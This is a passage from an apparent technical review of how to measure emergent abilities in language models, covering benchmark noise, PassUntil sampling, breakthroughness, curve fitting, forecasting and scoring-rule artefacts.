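Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At about 50% accuracy, the difference between two models' separate scores has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. It may not help on the flat stretch before a jump, where both models are guessing and their correct answers coincide only by luck.

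Wang also warns against judging noise by how much a training curve wobbles. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the wobble doesn't reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions. Even a perfectly smooth curve could be several points higher or lower on another test of the same skill.

### When a score of zero is not zero

On tasks where guessing practically never works, small models often get every question wrong. The standard formula then gives 0 ± 0, which is absurd. A better calculation asks how high the true success rate could be without making a total failure surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

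p ≈ 3 / n

So a zero on 200 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.5%.

This floor can make steady growth look like a jump. In an earlier table, the success rates of five models rose in exact proportion to their size, from 0.008% to 0.08%, 0.8%, 8% and 80%. On 200 questions, the first two models would probably score zero, and the third would score zero about one time in five. If all three did, the plot would show three zeros followed by scores of about 8% and 80%, and the hundredfold improvement across the first three models would not appear.

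Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, at chance level. A model whose true score is 27% on four-option questions has learned something, but a test needs about 1,800 questions before the 95% confidence interval around the chance score of 25% narrows to ±2 points.

Adding questions lowers the smallest nonzero accuracy a test can measure, and Schaeffer and colleagues added test data for this purpose when measuring GPT-3's arithmetic. When new questions are hard to write, an analyst can instead sample many more answers to the existing ones.

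### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this idea into a procedure they call PassUntil:

1. The model generates one answer to a question, with random sampling switched on.
2. A program checks the answer at once.
3. The model keeps answering until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes too long, it stops at a cap such as 100,000 answers.
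4. The score for the question is r / K, where K is the number of answers generated.
5. The average over all questions is the score for the task.

A model that needs 40,000 answers to pass a question twice scores 0.005% on it, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly have recorded zero. Sampling stops after a few answers on easy questions, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones.

When r is this small, the score is too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it more than an unlucky late one lowers it. With a true rate of 0.1%, the average score is 0.69% if sampling stops at the first success and 0.20% if it stops at the second. Using (r − 1) / (K − 1) instead, with r at least 2, removes this bias.

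Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that small models which would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 0.001%. These rates rose steadily with size. Three tasks closely followed the formula

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. The formula follows from the power law for loss. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the tokens' losses. If each of those losses falls towards zero as the same power of N, so does their sum. Suppose the sum starts at 11.5 and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The success rate then goes from 0.001% to 0.3%, 5.6% and 24%. An ordinary test would probably show this as one or two zeros and then a steep climb.

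To test the formula, Hu and colleagues fitted it to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one prediction from the average score on each task and another from separate fits for each question, supplemented by the loss on correct answers where successes were too rare.

| Task and model series | Actual score (%) | Predicted from the average (%) | Predicted question by question (%) |
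|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The paper's abstract highlights an error of 0.05%, the best result of the four. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a string of emoji, the question-by-question prediction was 19% too high. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the results are weak evidence about predictions over a tenfold gap. They do show that an ordinary test can miss real and regular improvement.

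Even with finer measurement, some tasks did not fit the formula. Hu and colleagues ran eight more tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow deliberately unusual patterns. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula predicts and the growth rate increased with model size, a pattern they call "accelerated emergence". The other three tasks lacked one or two data points because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. Forecasts based on small models can fail even when an accelerating curve is smooth, so finer measurement may smooth out a jump but leave it unpredictable.

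Hu and colleagues prove that if a task needs several steps to all succeed, and each step follows the formula, performance on the whole task improves more slowly with model size than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits it. This counts against the popular explanation that jumps occur because every step must succeed. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that a faster-improving one eventually overtakes the others. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it had more constants to adjust. Each task had only 20 questions, and Hu and colleagues call their own check of this explanation superficial.

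PassUntil works only on tasks that can be checked automatically and that a model can't pass by guessing. Hu and colleagues removed films with titles such as "It" from Emoji Movie because a model could produce a common word by accident. The method also can't distinguish very low success rates from zero, since a model that fails all 100,000 tries could still have a success rate of 0.003%.

### Noise between checkpoints and between runs

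Using more questions and more answers measures a checkpoint more precisely, but neighbouring checkpoints may still score differently. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the earliest large measurement of this kind of noise in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested 21 checkpoints from each. They report the standard deviation between seeds beside the 95% interval from the choice of questions, and note that the seed figure is generally smaller. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a 95% interval covers about two standard errors on each side, so the table below multiplies the seed figures by 1.96.

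| Benchmark | Questions | Range from seeds | Range from choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | ± 4.2 points | ± 8.3 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | ± 2.2 | ± 4.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | ± 1.6 | ± 2.7 |
| MATH | 5,000 | ± 0.5 | ± 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | ± 0.4 | ± 0.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | ± 1.1 | ± 0.7 |

By this comparison, the training seed affects scores more than the choice of questions does for MATH, MMLU and three others of the 14 entries that Madaan and colleagues list. Putting only the usual error bars on an MMLU curve would therefore understate how much the curve could change if the training run were repeated.

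Few developers can afford ten runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper estimate in the checkpoints that a single run already provides. They define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last checkpoints of one run

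The signal-to-noise ratio shows whether a benchmark can distinguish between models. For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, it was 40 on HellaSwag but only 0.9 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On MBPP, scores varied about as much between one model's checkpoints as across the whole range of different models. Madaan and colleagues had used a different ratio, a model's mean score divided by the standard deviation between seeds. That ratio can be high even when models do no better than chance, as on MMLU, where it was 348 for the probability their models gave to the correct option.

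Heineman and colleagues tested whether late checkpoints can substitute for repeated runs by training ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They compared noise across benchmarks using R², the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for. Noise in the last checkpoints had an R² of 0.82 with noise from starting weights, 0.86 with noise from data order, and 0.95 with noise between checkpoints over the whole run. Late checkpoints are therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but the correlations don't show that the amounts of noise are equal. Checkpoints from one run also can't show whether other runs would form separate clusters of successes and failures.

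A handful of checkpoints gives only a rough estimate of the noise in a model's scores. Heineman and colleagues found that estimates from 20 checkpoints were usually within 20% of the estimate from 30, but the 20 were drawn from the same 30, so some agreement was expected. An estimate from 20 independent scores would have about a 78% chance of being within 20% of the true value.

### Which remedies worked

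Heineman and colleagues judged remedies partly by decision accuracy, the share of training dataset pairs that small models ranked in the same order as large models.

- **Averaging checkpoints.** Replacing the final score with an average of the last few raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gains on single tasks were mostly below one point, and a few tasks got slightly worse. Averaging also reduced the error of forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 20 of 30 tasks.
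- **Scoring in bits per byte.** Measuring how well the model predicts the correct answer's text, instead of marking its answers right or wrong, raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks.
- **Dropping noisy parts of a test.** The best 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the whole test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Ten of the 20 subjects with the worst ratios were also among the 20 in which at least 5% of questions contained errors.

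Adding test questions helped less than the standard error formula might suggest. On some benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio hardly improved beyond 1,000 questions, because extra questions don't reduce the real differences between checkpoints.

Averaging can be combined with pairing. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

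Averaging scores across checkpoints can hide a jump. If a score leaps from 20 to 60 between two checkpoints, a five-checkpoint moving average will spread the rise over five steps and make it look gradual. It is safer to average separately on each side of the suspected jump and compare the two averages. Changing the score to bits per byte also has a drawback, because it measures something different from the share of correct answers.

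### Searching many curves for a jump

Error bars are calculated as if the analyst chose the curve before seeing it. An analyst who searches many curves for jumps will find some by chance. Suppose 200 tasks each have 100 four-option questions, and five models guess every answer. Each task's curve has four steps between models, which makes 800 steps. If the analyst counts any rise of at least 12 points as a jump, each step has about a 3% chance of qualifying, so the search will find about 24 jumps.

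One remedy is to raise the threshold for counting a change as a jump from 12 points to about 24. This would keep the chance of even one false jump across all 800 steps below 5%, but it would also miss many real jumps. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides standard statistical routines for evaluations with many models and many benchmarks.

New questions are a better remedy when the analyst can get them. If the models answer 100 new questions on each of the 24 suspect tasks, fewer than one false jump should pass the 12-point threshold again. A real jump from 25% to 55% would pass more than 99% of the time. The new scores also give a less biased estimate of the jump's size, because searching for jumps tends to pick out tasks where luck exaggerated the rise.

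Choosing tasks by how tidy their curves look causes a related problem. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of LilMoo, a Hindi model with 600 million parameters, on ten benchmarks. They measured how much each score changed from one checkpoint to the next, how large its mean was relative to its variation, and how closely it rose with training. They then kept six and dropped four, including a film-review test on which scores tended to fall. This is a sensible way to choose tests for monitoring a training run, but a study of curve shapes that started from those six would have excluded possible inverse and trendless curves. Comparing LilMoo with rival models on the same six might also favour LilMoo. The choice also involved judgement, since Fatimah and colleagues kept MMLU after describing its curve as erratic.

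If new questions aren't available, the analyst can split the test at random before looking at any scores, search for jumps in one half and check whether they appear in the other. Halving a 200-question test widens the 95% confidence interval at 25% accuracy from ±6.0 to ±8.5 points. Neither new questions nor a split test can show whether another training run would have jumped at the same model size, because both test the same models.

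## Measuring a jump and testing whether it is there

Testing on new questions can confirm that one model really scores higher than the next smaller one, but a steady climb would also produce real rises. To show that a rise is a jump, the analyst also needs to measure how far it exceeds the rises at other steps and judge whether a gradual curve plus noise could have produced a difference that large.

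### Breakthroughness and linearity

Srivastava and colleagues, the team behind BIG-Bench, proposed two measures in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas, which in words are

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. R is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest, so R is negative for a falling curve. U-shaped curves need separate tests, which a later section covers.

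If five models score 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.70, the steps between them are 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.43, and the squared steps are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.1849. The median of the squares is 0.00025, halfway between the middle two, and its square root is 0.0158. R is 0.45, so breakthroughness is 0.45 / 0.0158, or about 28. Linearity is only 2.1 because it uses the mean of the squares, which the large step raises far more than the median. The table gives both measures for this curve and three others, along with width, which is explained below.

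| Scores | Breakthroughness | Linearity | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.27, 0.70 | 28 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.25, 0.36, 0.47, 0.58, 0.70 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.25, 0.29, 0.23, 0.27, 0.70 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.48, 0.70 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.25 |

Linearity can't exceed the number of steps, and it reaches that maximum when all steps are equal. If the curve rises in one step and is flat everywhere else, linearity equals the square root of the number of steps. These two values are 4 and 2 for five models, and 7 and 2.6 for eight, so linearity is comparable only between curves with the same number of models.

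The first and third curves end with the same 43-point step, but the third's breakthroughness is one-third of the first's. The third curve's first four scores vary by a few points, which raises the median step and lowers the ratio. On a small test, scores vary this much by chance. If four models guess on four-option questions and a fifth scores 70%, breakthroughness will typically be around 10 on a test of 200 questions and around 30 on a test of 2,000. A ranking of tasks by breakthroughness therefore partly reflects how many questions each task has.

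The fourth curve shows a worse problem. It is flat for three models and then climbs 45 points over the last two steps, but its breakthroughness is lower than that of the steady climb because half of its steps are large, which makes the median large too. Adding a model in the middle of a jump is the right thing to do, but it can make the jump disappear from this measure.

High values can mislead as well. Breakthroughness is a ratio, so a curve that rises only 4.5 points, from 0.250 to 0.295, in the same pattern as the first row also gets 28. If the small models all score exactly zero, the median step is zero and the formula divides by zero. The formula also ignores how far apart the models are in size.

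Schaeffer and colleagues, who call the same measure the emergence score, warn that it only suggests emergence. Their survey of BIG-Bench, covered in the next section, therefore also used curves that a person had labelled by eye. The score can also vary with the training seed. On one task, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave curves with high breakthroughness and others gave nearly straight ones.

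*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) offers a measure that avoids some of these problems. It fits the closest curve that never falls, which averages out small dips, then finds where this curve has completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its total rise, with the models spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The 50% point is the position of the transition, and the distance between the 25% and 75% points is its width. The paper applies this to single questions, but the calculation works equally well on whole-test scores, and the last column of the table shows the results. The first and third curves now agree, and the fourth falls between them and the steady climb. However, the width doesn't measure whether the rise is bigger than the noise, and a fit that never falls will hide a real dip.

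### What each fitted curve assumes

All three measures reduce a curve to a single number. Fitting a formula to the scores gives more detail, such as where the curve bends and how steeply it rises, but the formula limits what the analyst can find. The table compares four common choices. The last column lists the number of models needed, calculated as the number of constants to fit plus two, which is the bare minimum for checking whether the formula fits.

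| Curve | Assumption | Constants | Fewest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points | 2 | 4 |
| Sigmoid | The score leaves a floor, climbs, and levels off at a ceiling | 4 | 6 |
| Two joined lines | The slope changes once, at a single point | 4 | 6 |
| Broken power law, one break | The error follows one power law and then another | 6 | 8 |

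A straight line must fail eventually, because scores can't go above 100%. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, has a better justification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that accuracy rises roughly in line with a model's general capability, except where a benchmark is so hard or so easy that scores stick at 0% or 100%. A sigmoid approximates this with rounded corners:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

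where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the steepness. On a multiple-choice test the floor should be chance level instead of zero. If this account is right, a flat stretch followed by a climb is what steady growth in capability normally looks like on a benchmark. The S shape is then no evidence of a jump, and only an unusually high steepness would be. Fixing the floor at chance and the ceiling at 100% leaves two constants to fit, but a test with errors in its answer key may have a lower ceiling.

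Two joined lines are easier to read, since the fit gives a break point and a slope on each side. The sharp corner is a simplification. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* replaces it with a bend of adjustable sharpness. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is model size, compute or the amount of data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, and b sets the height of the curve. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and y − a falls with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the last factor behaves like (x/d)^(−c), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c. The break lies at d and has size c, and f controls its sharpness. Values of f near zero produce a corner. Each further break adds another factor with three more constants. If the curve starts with a flat stretch at a known chance level,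 c₀ is zero and b follows from a, which leaves four constants for a single break.

Simpler power laws can only rise or only fall, whereas this formula can also change direction. A good fit proves little, however, because the formula can match any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also calls any curve with at least one break "emergent", which includes practically every curve it plots. A jump in the ordinary sense requires a large c and a small f.

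To choose the number of breaks, the paper suggests holding back the largest few of the points available for fitting, fitting the rest with each number of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the held-back points. This guards against adding breaks that only fit noise. The method needs more models than most families have, and it doesn't show whether the chosen break could have arisen by chance.

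### Testing for a break

Two joined lines always fit a curve at least as well as one straight line, because they can bend. So even when a straight line fits badly and two joined lines fit well, the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce.

An ordinary significance test is enough if the break point was chosen in advance, based on theory or an earlier study. Usually, though, the analyst tries every possible break point and keeps the best one, which raises the same problem as searching many curves. With eight candidates and a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, the overall risk would be 34% if the tests were independent. Because they overlap, the true risk is between 5% and 34%. Testing each candidate at the 0.64% significance level would keep the overall risk within 5% for eight independent tests, but would be stricter than necessary for overlapping ones.

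A simulation gives the threshold directly:

1. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the real scores.
2. For each model, the computer draws an artificial score. It takes the smooth curve's value as the probability of a correct answer, draws as many answers as the test has questions, and adds random variation of the size that separates training seeds.
3. The computer searches the artificial curve for its best break, in exactly the way the analyst searched the real one, and records how much the break improved the fit.
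4. It repeats the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. The share of artificial curves with an improvement at least as large as the real one estimates how often a smooth curve would look this broken.

The same procedure works for breakthroughness, width or the largest step, and for breaks in trends over time, which are covered in a later section. Drawing each model's answers separately slightly exaggerates the noise in score differences between neighbouring models, because in reality the same questions are hard for both. This makes the test more likely to miss jumps.

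The result depends heavily on which smooth curve the analyst chooses in step 1. In the first row of the earlier table, where the models are ten times apart in size and the test has 200 questions, the best straight line misses the last score by 17 points, or about five standard errors, so the simulation would reject it. But with enough questions, the simulation would also reject a straight line when the scores only bend gently. A sigmoid with no limit on its steepness would almost never be rejected, because it can become steep enough to fit almost any jump.

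The analyst should therefore decide beforehand how steep a curve can be and still count as gradual. One possible rule is that the middle 80% of the rise must take at least a hundredfold increase in size. On a sigmoid, each tenfold increase can then multiply the ratio of completed to remaining rise by at most nine. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, one of the closest curves that obey this rule passes through 25, 25, 26, 34 and 67. The real scores were 25, 26, 25, 27 and 70. The largest gap is at the fourth model, which scored 27 instead of 34, only about two standard errors on 200 questions. So even a breakthroughness of 28 is only borderline evidence against a gradual curve, and variation between seeds would weaken it further. On 2,000 questions the same gap would be almost seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

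Adding more questions can't make up for having too few model sizes. If the five models run from 10 million to 100 billion parameters, only one of them lies beyond the break in the first row. With no models between 10 and 100 billion, two joined lines fit equally well whether the climb from 26 to 70 starts at 10 billion or at 90 billion. Testing models of 20 and 50 billion parameters would distinguish these cases. Their expected scores are about 39 and 57 if the score climbs steadily from 10 billion, and 26 for both if the climb starts at 90 billion.

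This is a reason to spend the budget on sizes close to the suspected break. For extrapolating a smooth curve, however, Lourie and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a few widely separated sizes should be far more informative than many neighbouring ones. A model family designed for one purpose may therefore work poorly for the other.

### Forecasting the largest model

None of these tests shows whether anyone could have predicted the jump. For example, the success rates in an earlier table grew in exact proportion to model size and have a breakthroughness of about 16. But anyone who measured the small models precisely enough could have predicted the last score by multiplying by ten.

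To test predictability, the analyst forecasts the largest model's hidden score from the smaller models, as described earlier. The forecast needs an interval, because a miss of ten points means little if errors of fifteen were plausible. Most methods give only a single best guess, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025). To get an interval, the analyst can use the simulation above, refitting the formula to each artificial set of small-model scores and recording how widely the forecasts spread. The interval must also include the noise in the hidden score. This method assumes the formula is correct, so the interval is too narrow if the formula is wrong.

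Sigmoids are particularly hard to extrapolate from their flat end. The two in this table both have a floor of zero, but one has a ceiling of 40% and the other 80%.

| Parameters | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 million | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 billion | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 27 |
| 100 billion | 36 | 67 |

The two curves differ by less than 0.2 points up to 1 billion parameters, which is too little for any ordinary benchmark to detect. They are this close because a sigmoid far below its midpoint is nearly exponential. In this example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint to a model twice as large leaves that exponential unchanged, so the small models' scores contain almost no information about where the curve will level off.

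Forecasting past a true break is harder. Lourie and colleagues, in their study of 46 tasks, point out that the function describing one part of such a curve doesn't apply to the rest, so fitting the first part more carefully won't help. The data may even have to extend well past the break. For four-digit addition, the forecast in the noise-free simulation in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* required points only up to about the break, at 415 examples. With real scores, even averaged over more than 1,000 training runs at each point, the forecast was accurate only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples.

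Small errors in a fit also grow with distance from the data when the curve has no break. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted the same loss formula to several independent samples of 128 training runs with their smallest models. The fits agreed closely near the data and then drifted apart, because their estimates of the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale can remove, were very different. Such differences could reverse a practical conclusion, as they found when comparing two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range. The design that did worse at every size they tested was forecast to eventually overtake the other when each design had its own estimate of the irreducible loss, but not when the two shared one estimate.

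Another approach is to look for an earlier sign of the ability in small models. One way is to sample thousands of answers until one passes, as described in the previous section. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another, which Snell and colleagues developed in 2024. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and a formula fitted to this shift estimates when it will appear without fine-tuning. The method can work where ordinary scores are flat, but it assumes that the ability fine-tuning produces in small models is the same one that larger models will develop.

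### How accurate the forecasts are

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* compared its formula with four simpler ones on 20 language curves and reports that it extrapolated best on 75% of them. Ten of the curves show loss on language modelling or translation, which is usually smooth. The other ten show error rates on five BIG-Bench tasks, each with one and with two examples in the prompt, and the paper's formula extrapolated best on seven of these. All ten plot error rate against the amount of training data for a single model size, so they provide little evidence about forecasting from small models to large ones.

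For that purpose the paper used the eight sizes of GPT-3, fitting seven and predicting the largest, which is more than ten times the size of the next largest. The forecasts were accurate on some tasks. On many others, the paper reports, scores varied so much between training runs that an accurate forecast would need considerably more than seven sizes. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a formula to predict scores from both training compute and the length of the text given to the model. It makes a stronger claim, reporting that its fits hold for unseen models across three orders of magnitude in compute. But it fitted the formula to versions of two Llama 2 models on only three kinds of task, so its results don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

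The largest recent comparison is *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, in which Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. The results below are for their most accurate network, which received the individual probabilities of 256,000 tokens as well as the past accuracies. It was trained on data from 144 runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of training text. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves. They tested the network on a new seed, on a held-out text collection, and on two unfamiliar model families with up to 12 billion parameters.

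The average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to each task. The sigmoid and the broken power law both used the true future loss, which gave them an advantage. The simplest forecast in the table is always the task's average accuracy in the training data. Its overall error and the broken power law's were calculated for this report from the errors on individual tasks.

| Task | Task average | Sigmoid | Broken power law | Neural network |
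|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| All 66 tasks | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The network clearly beat the formulas on most tasks. About 90% of its advantage over the sigmoid came from learning how accuracy curves usually continue, and the rest came from the token probabilities. It ranked pairs of training runs correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid. Its 80% forecast intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes, so they were close to well calibrated.

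But 57 of the 66 tasks are the separate subjects of MMLU, so the overall average mostly reflects one exam. Scores on that exam moved so little that always forecasting the task average missed by only 3.9 points, and the broken power law did slightly worse. Low errors on such flat curves are poor evidence that a method can foresee a jump. If the network had entirely missed a 40-point jump on one of the 66 tasks, its average error would have risen by at most 0.6 points.

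The network also forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun, which is a different problem from predicting how a large model will perform before anyone trains it. A developer worried about sudden abilities would need forecasts made only from smaller models, with the errors for the curves that jumped listed separately.

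## Jumps produced by the scoring rule

A jump that passes every test in the previous section can still come from the scoring rule, the function that turns a model's output into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) used a few short formulas to show how.

### How steady progress becomes a jump

Suppose a model's loss on each token of the answer follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

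loss per token = (c / N)^α

where c and α are positive constants. The probability of the correct token is then

p = exp(−loss per token)

An exact-match rule gives a point only if the whole answer agrees with the reference answer. If the answer has L tokens, and getting one right doesn't affect the chance of getting the others right, then

chance of a point ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the fewest tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

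| Chance per token | Loss per token | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

When all 20 tokens of an answer must be correct, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only about 1 point to the score, while the smaller rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 70. Schaeffer and colleagues identify two other things that make the climb look more abrupt. The test may have too few questions to measure the low scores of small models, which repeated sampling can fix, and the plot may include too few large models.

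The formula for p assumes that the software picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. If the software always picks the most probable token, a correct token with a probability of 0.6 is certain to be picked. In that case, p is better read as the share of tokens that the model gets right.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. The model got about 1% of answers right at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. Taking −ln of these scores gives whole-answer losses of 4.6 and 2.5. A power law fitted to those two points has an α of 0.78 and predicts a score of 72% at 175 billion parameters, compared with the actual 80%. If the smallest model's true rate was 0.3% instead of 1%, the prediction rises to 86%. The jump from 8% to 80% is therefore about what steady improvement would have produced, although a prediction made after the result is known is weak evidence.

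Under these formulas, the scoring rule also can't produce a steep jump alone. An exact-match score gains at most about 85 × α points for every tenfold increase in model size, however long the answer is. Longer answers only move the climb to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues' α for ordinary text was 0.076, which would allow about six points. GPT-3's loss on sums must have fallen much faster with size than its loss on text in general, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why.

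On a logarithmic size axis, partial credit shifts the curve without changing its shape. The chance of getting each token right follows the same S-shaped curve as the exact-match score, but at smaller model sizes. With five tokens and an α of 0.78, the sizes differ by a factor of about eight, so a model with 1 billion parameters has about the same chance of getting one token right as a model with 8 billion has of getting all five. A plot of edit distance often looks gradual because even the smallest models on it are already on the rising part of the curve.

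### Tests on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models by asking them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily instead. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

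Berti and colleagues are not convinced, because some of the edit-distance curves are irregular and Schaeffer and colleagues claim a qualitative match with their formula without giving error bounds or a statistical test. They also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic ability. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

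Edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, but it can still show that the outputs were changing before the exact-match score moved. A bigger risk is that partial credit rewards an easier skill. The last digit of 37 × 48 is the last digit of 7 × 8, so a model that can multiply single digits but can't carry will always get it right. Edit distance could then improve steadily because of the easy digits, even if accuracy on the harder middle digits jumped. Plotting accuracy separately for each digit would show whether this happened.

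The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if a jump is a property of the models, it should appear under every reasonable scoring rule. They found high breakthroughness under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred rules. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps Wei and colleagues had identified by hand appeared under two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

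The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common those two rules are. If they accounted for nine-tenths of all BIG-Bench curves, about nine-tenths of the jumps would fall under them even if the choice of rule had no effect. The breakthroughness result has a high cutoff, which could miss real jumps under any scoring rule. According to Berti and colleagues, a curve needed a breakthroughness above 100 to count as emergent. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that curve a jump, but its breakthroughness is only 8.5.

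Schaeffer and colleagues add that some reported jumps may be flukes, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family. They put the number at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for chance to produce many flukes.

For the third test they turned to Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, and picked tasks with a jump under multiple-choice grade. They rescored these with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that the model gives to the options:

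Brier score = Σ (probability given to the option − 1 if the option is correct, or 0 if it is wrong)²

Lower is better. The jumps disappeared.

Du and colleagues object that a Brier score can improve without any learning. If the correct answers to a set of four-option questions are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives 25% to every option scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

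Du and colleagues applied this correction to the LaMDA results and concluded that only the largest model beat random guessing, which would bring the jump back. They guessed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, because one small model's score otherwise looked too low. If the guess is right, the smooth decline mostly shows small models becoming less overconfident. Recomputing the scores from LaMDA's stored probabilities would test this.

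In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off rose sharply. In another experiment, models learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually, but it appeared to jump when a model had to get several characters right to earn a point. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that their argument covers only some of the reported cases.

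### Multiple choice and the wrong options

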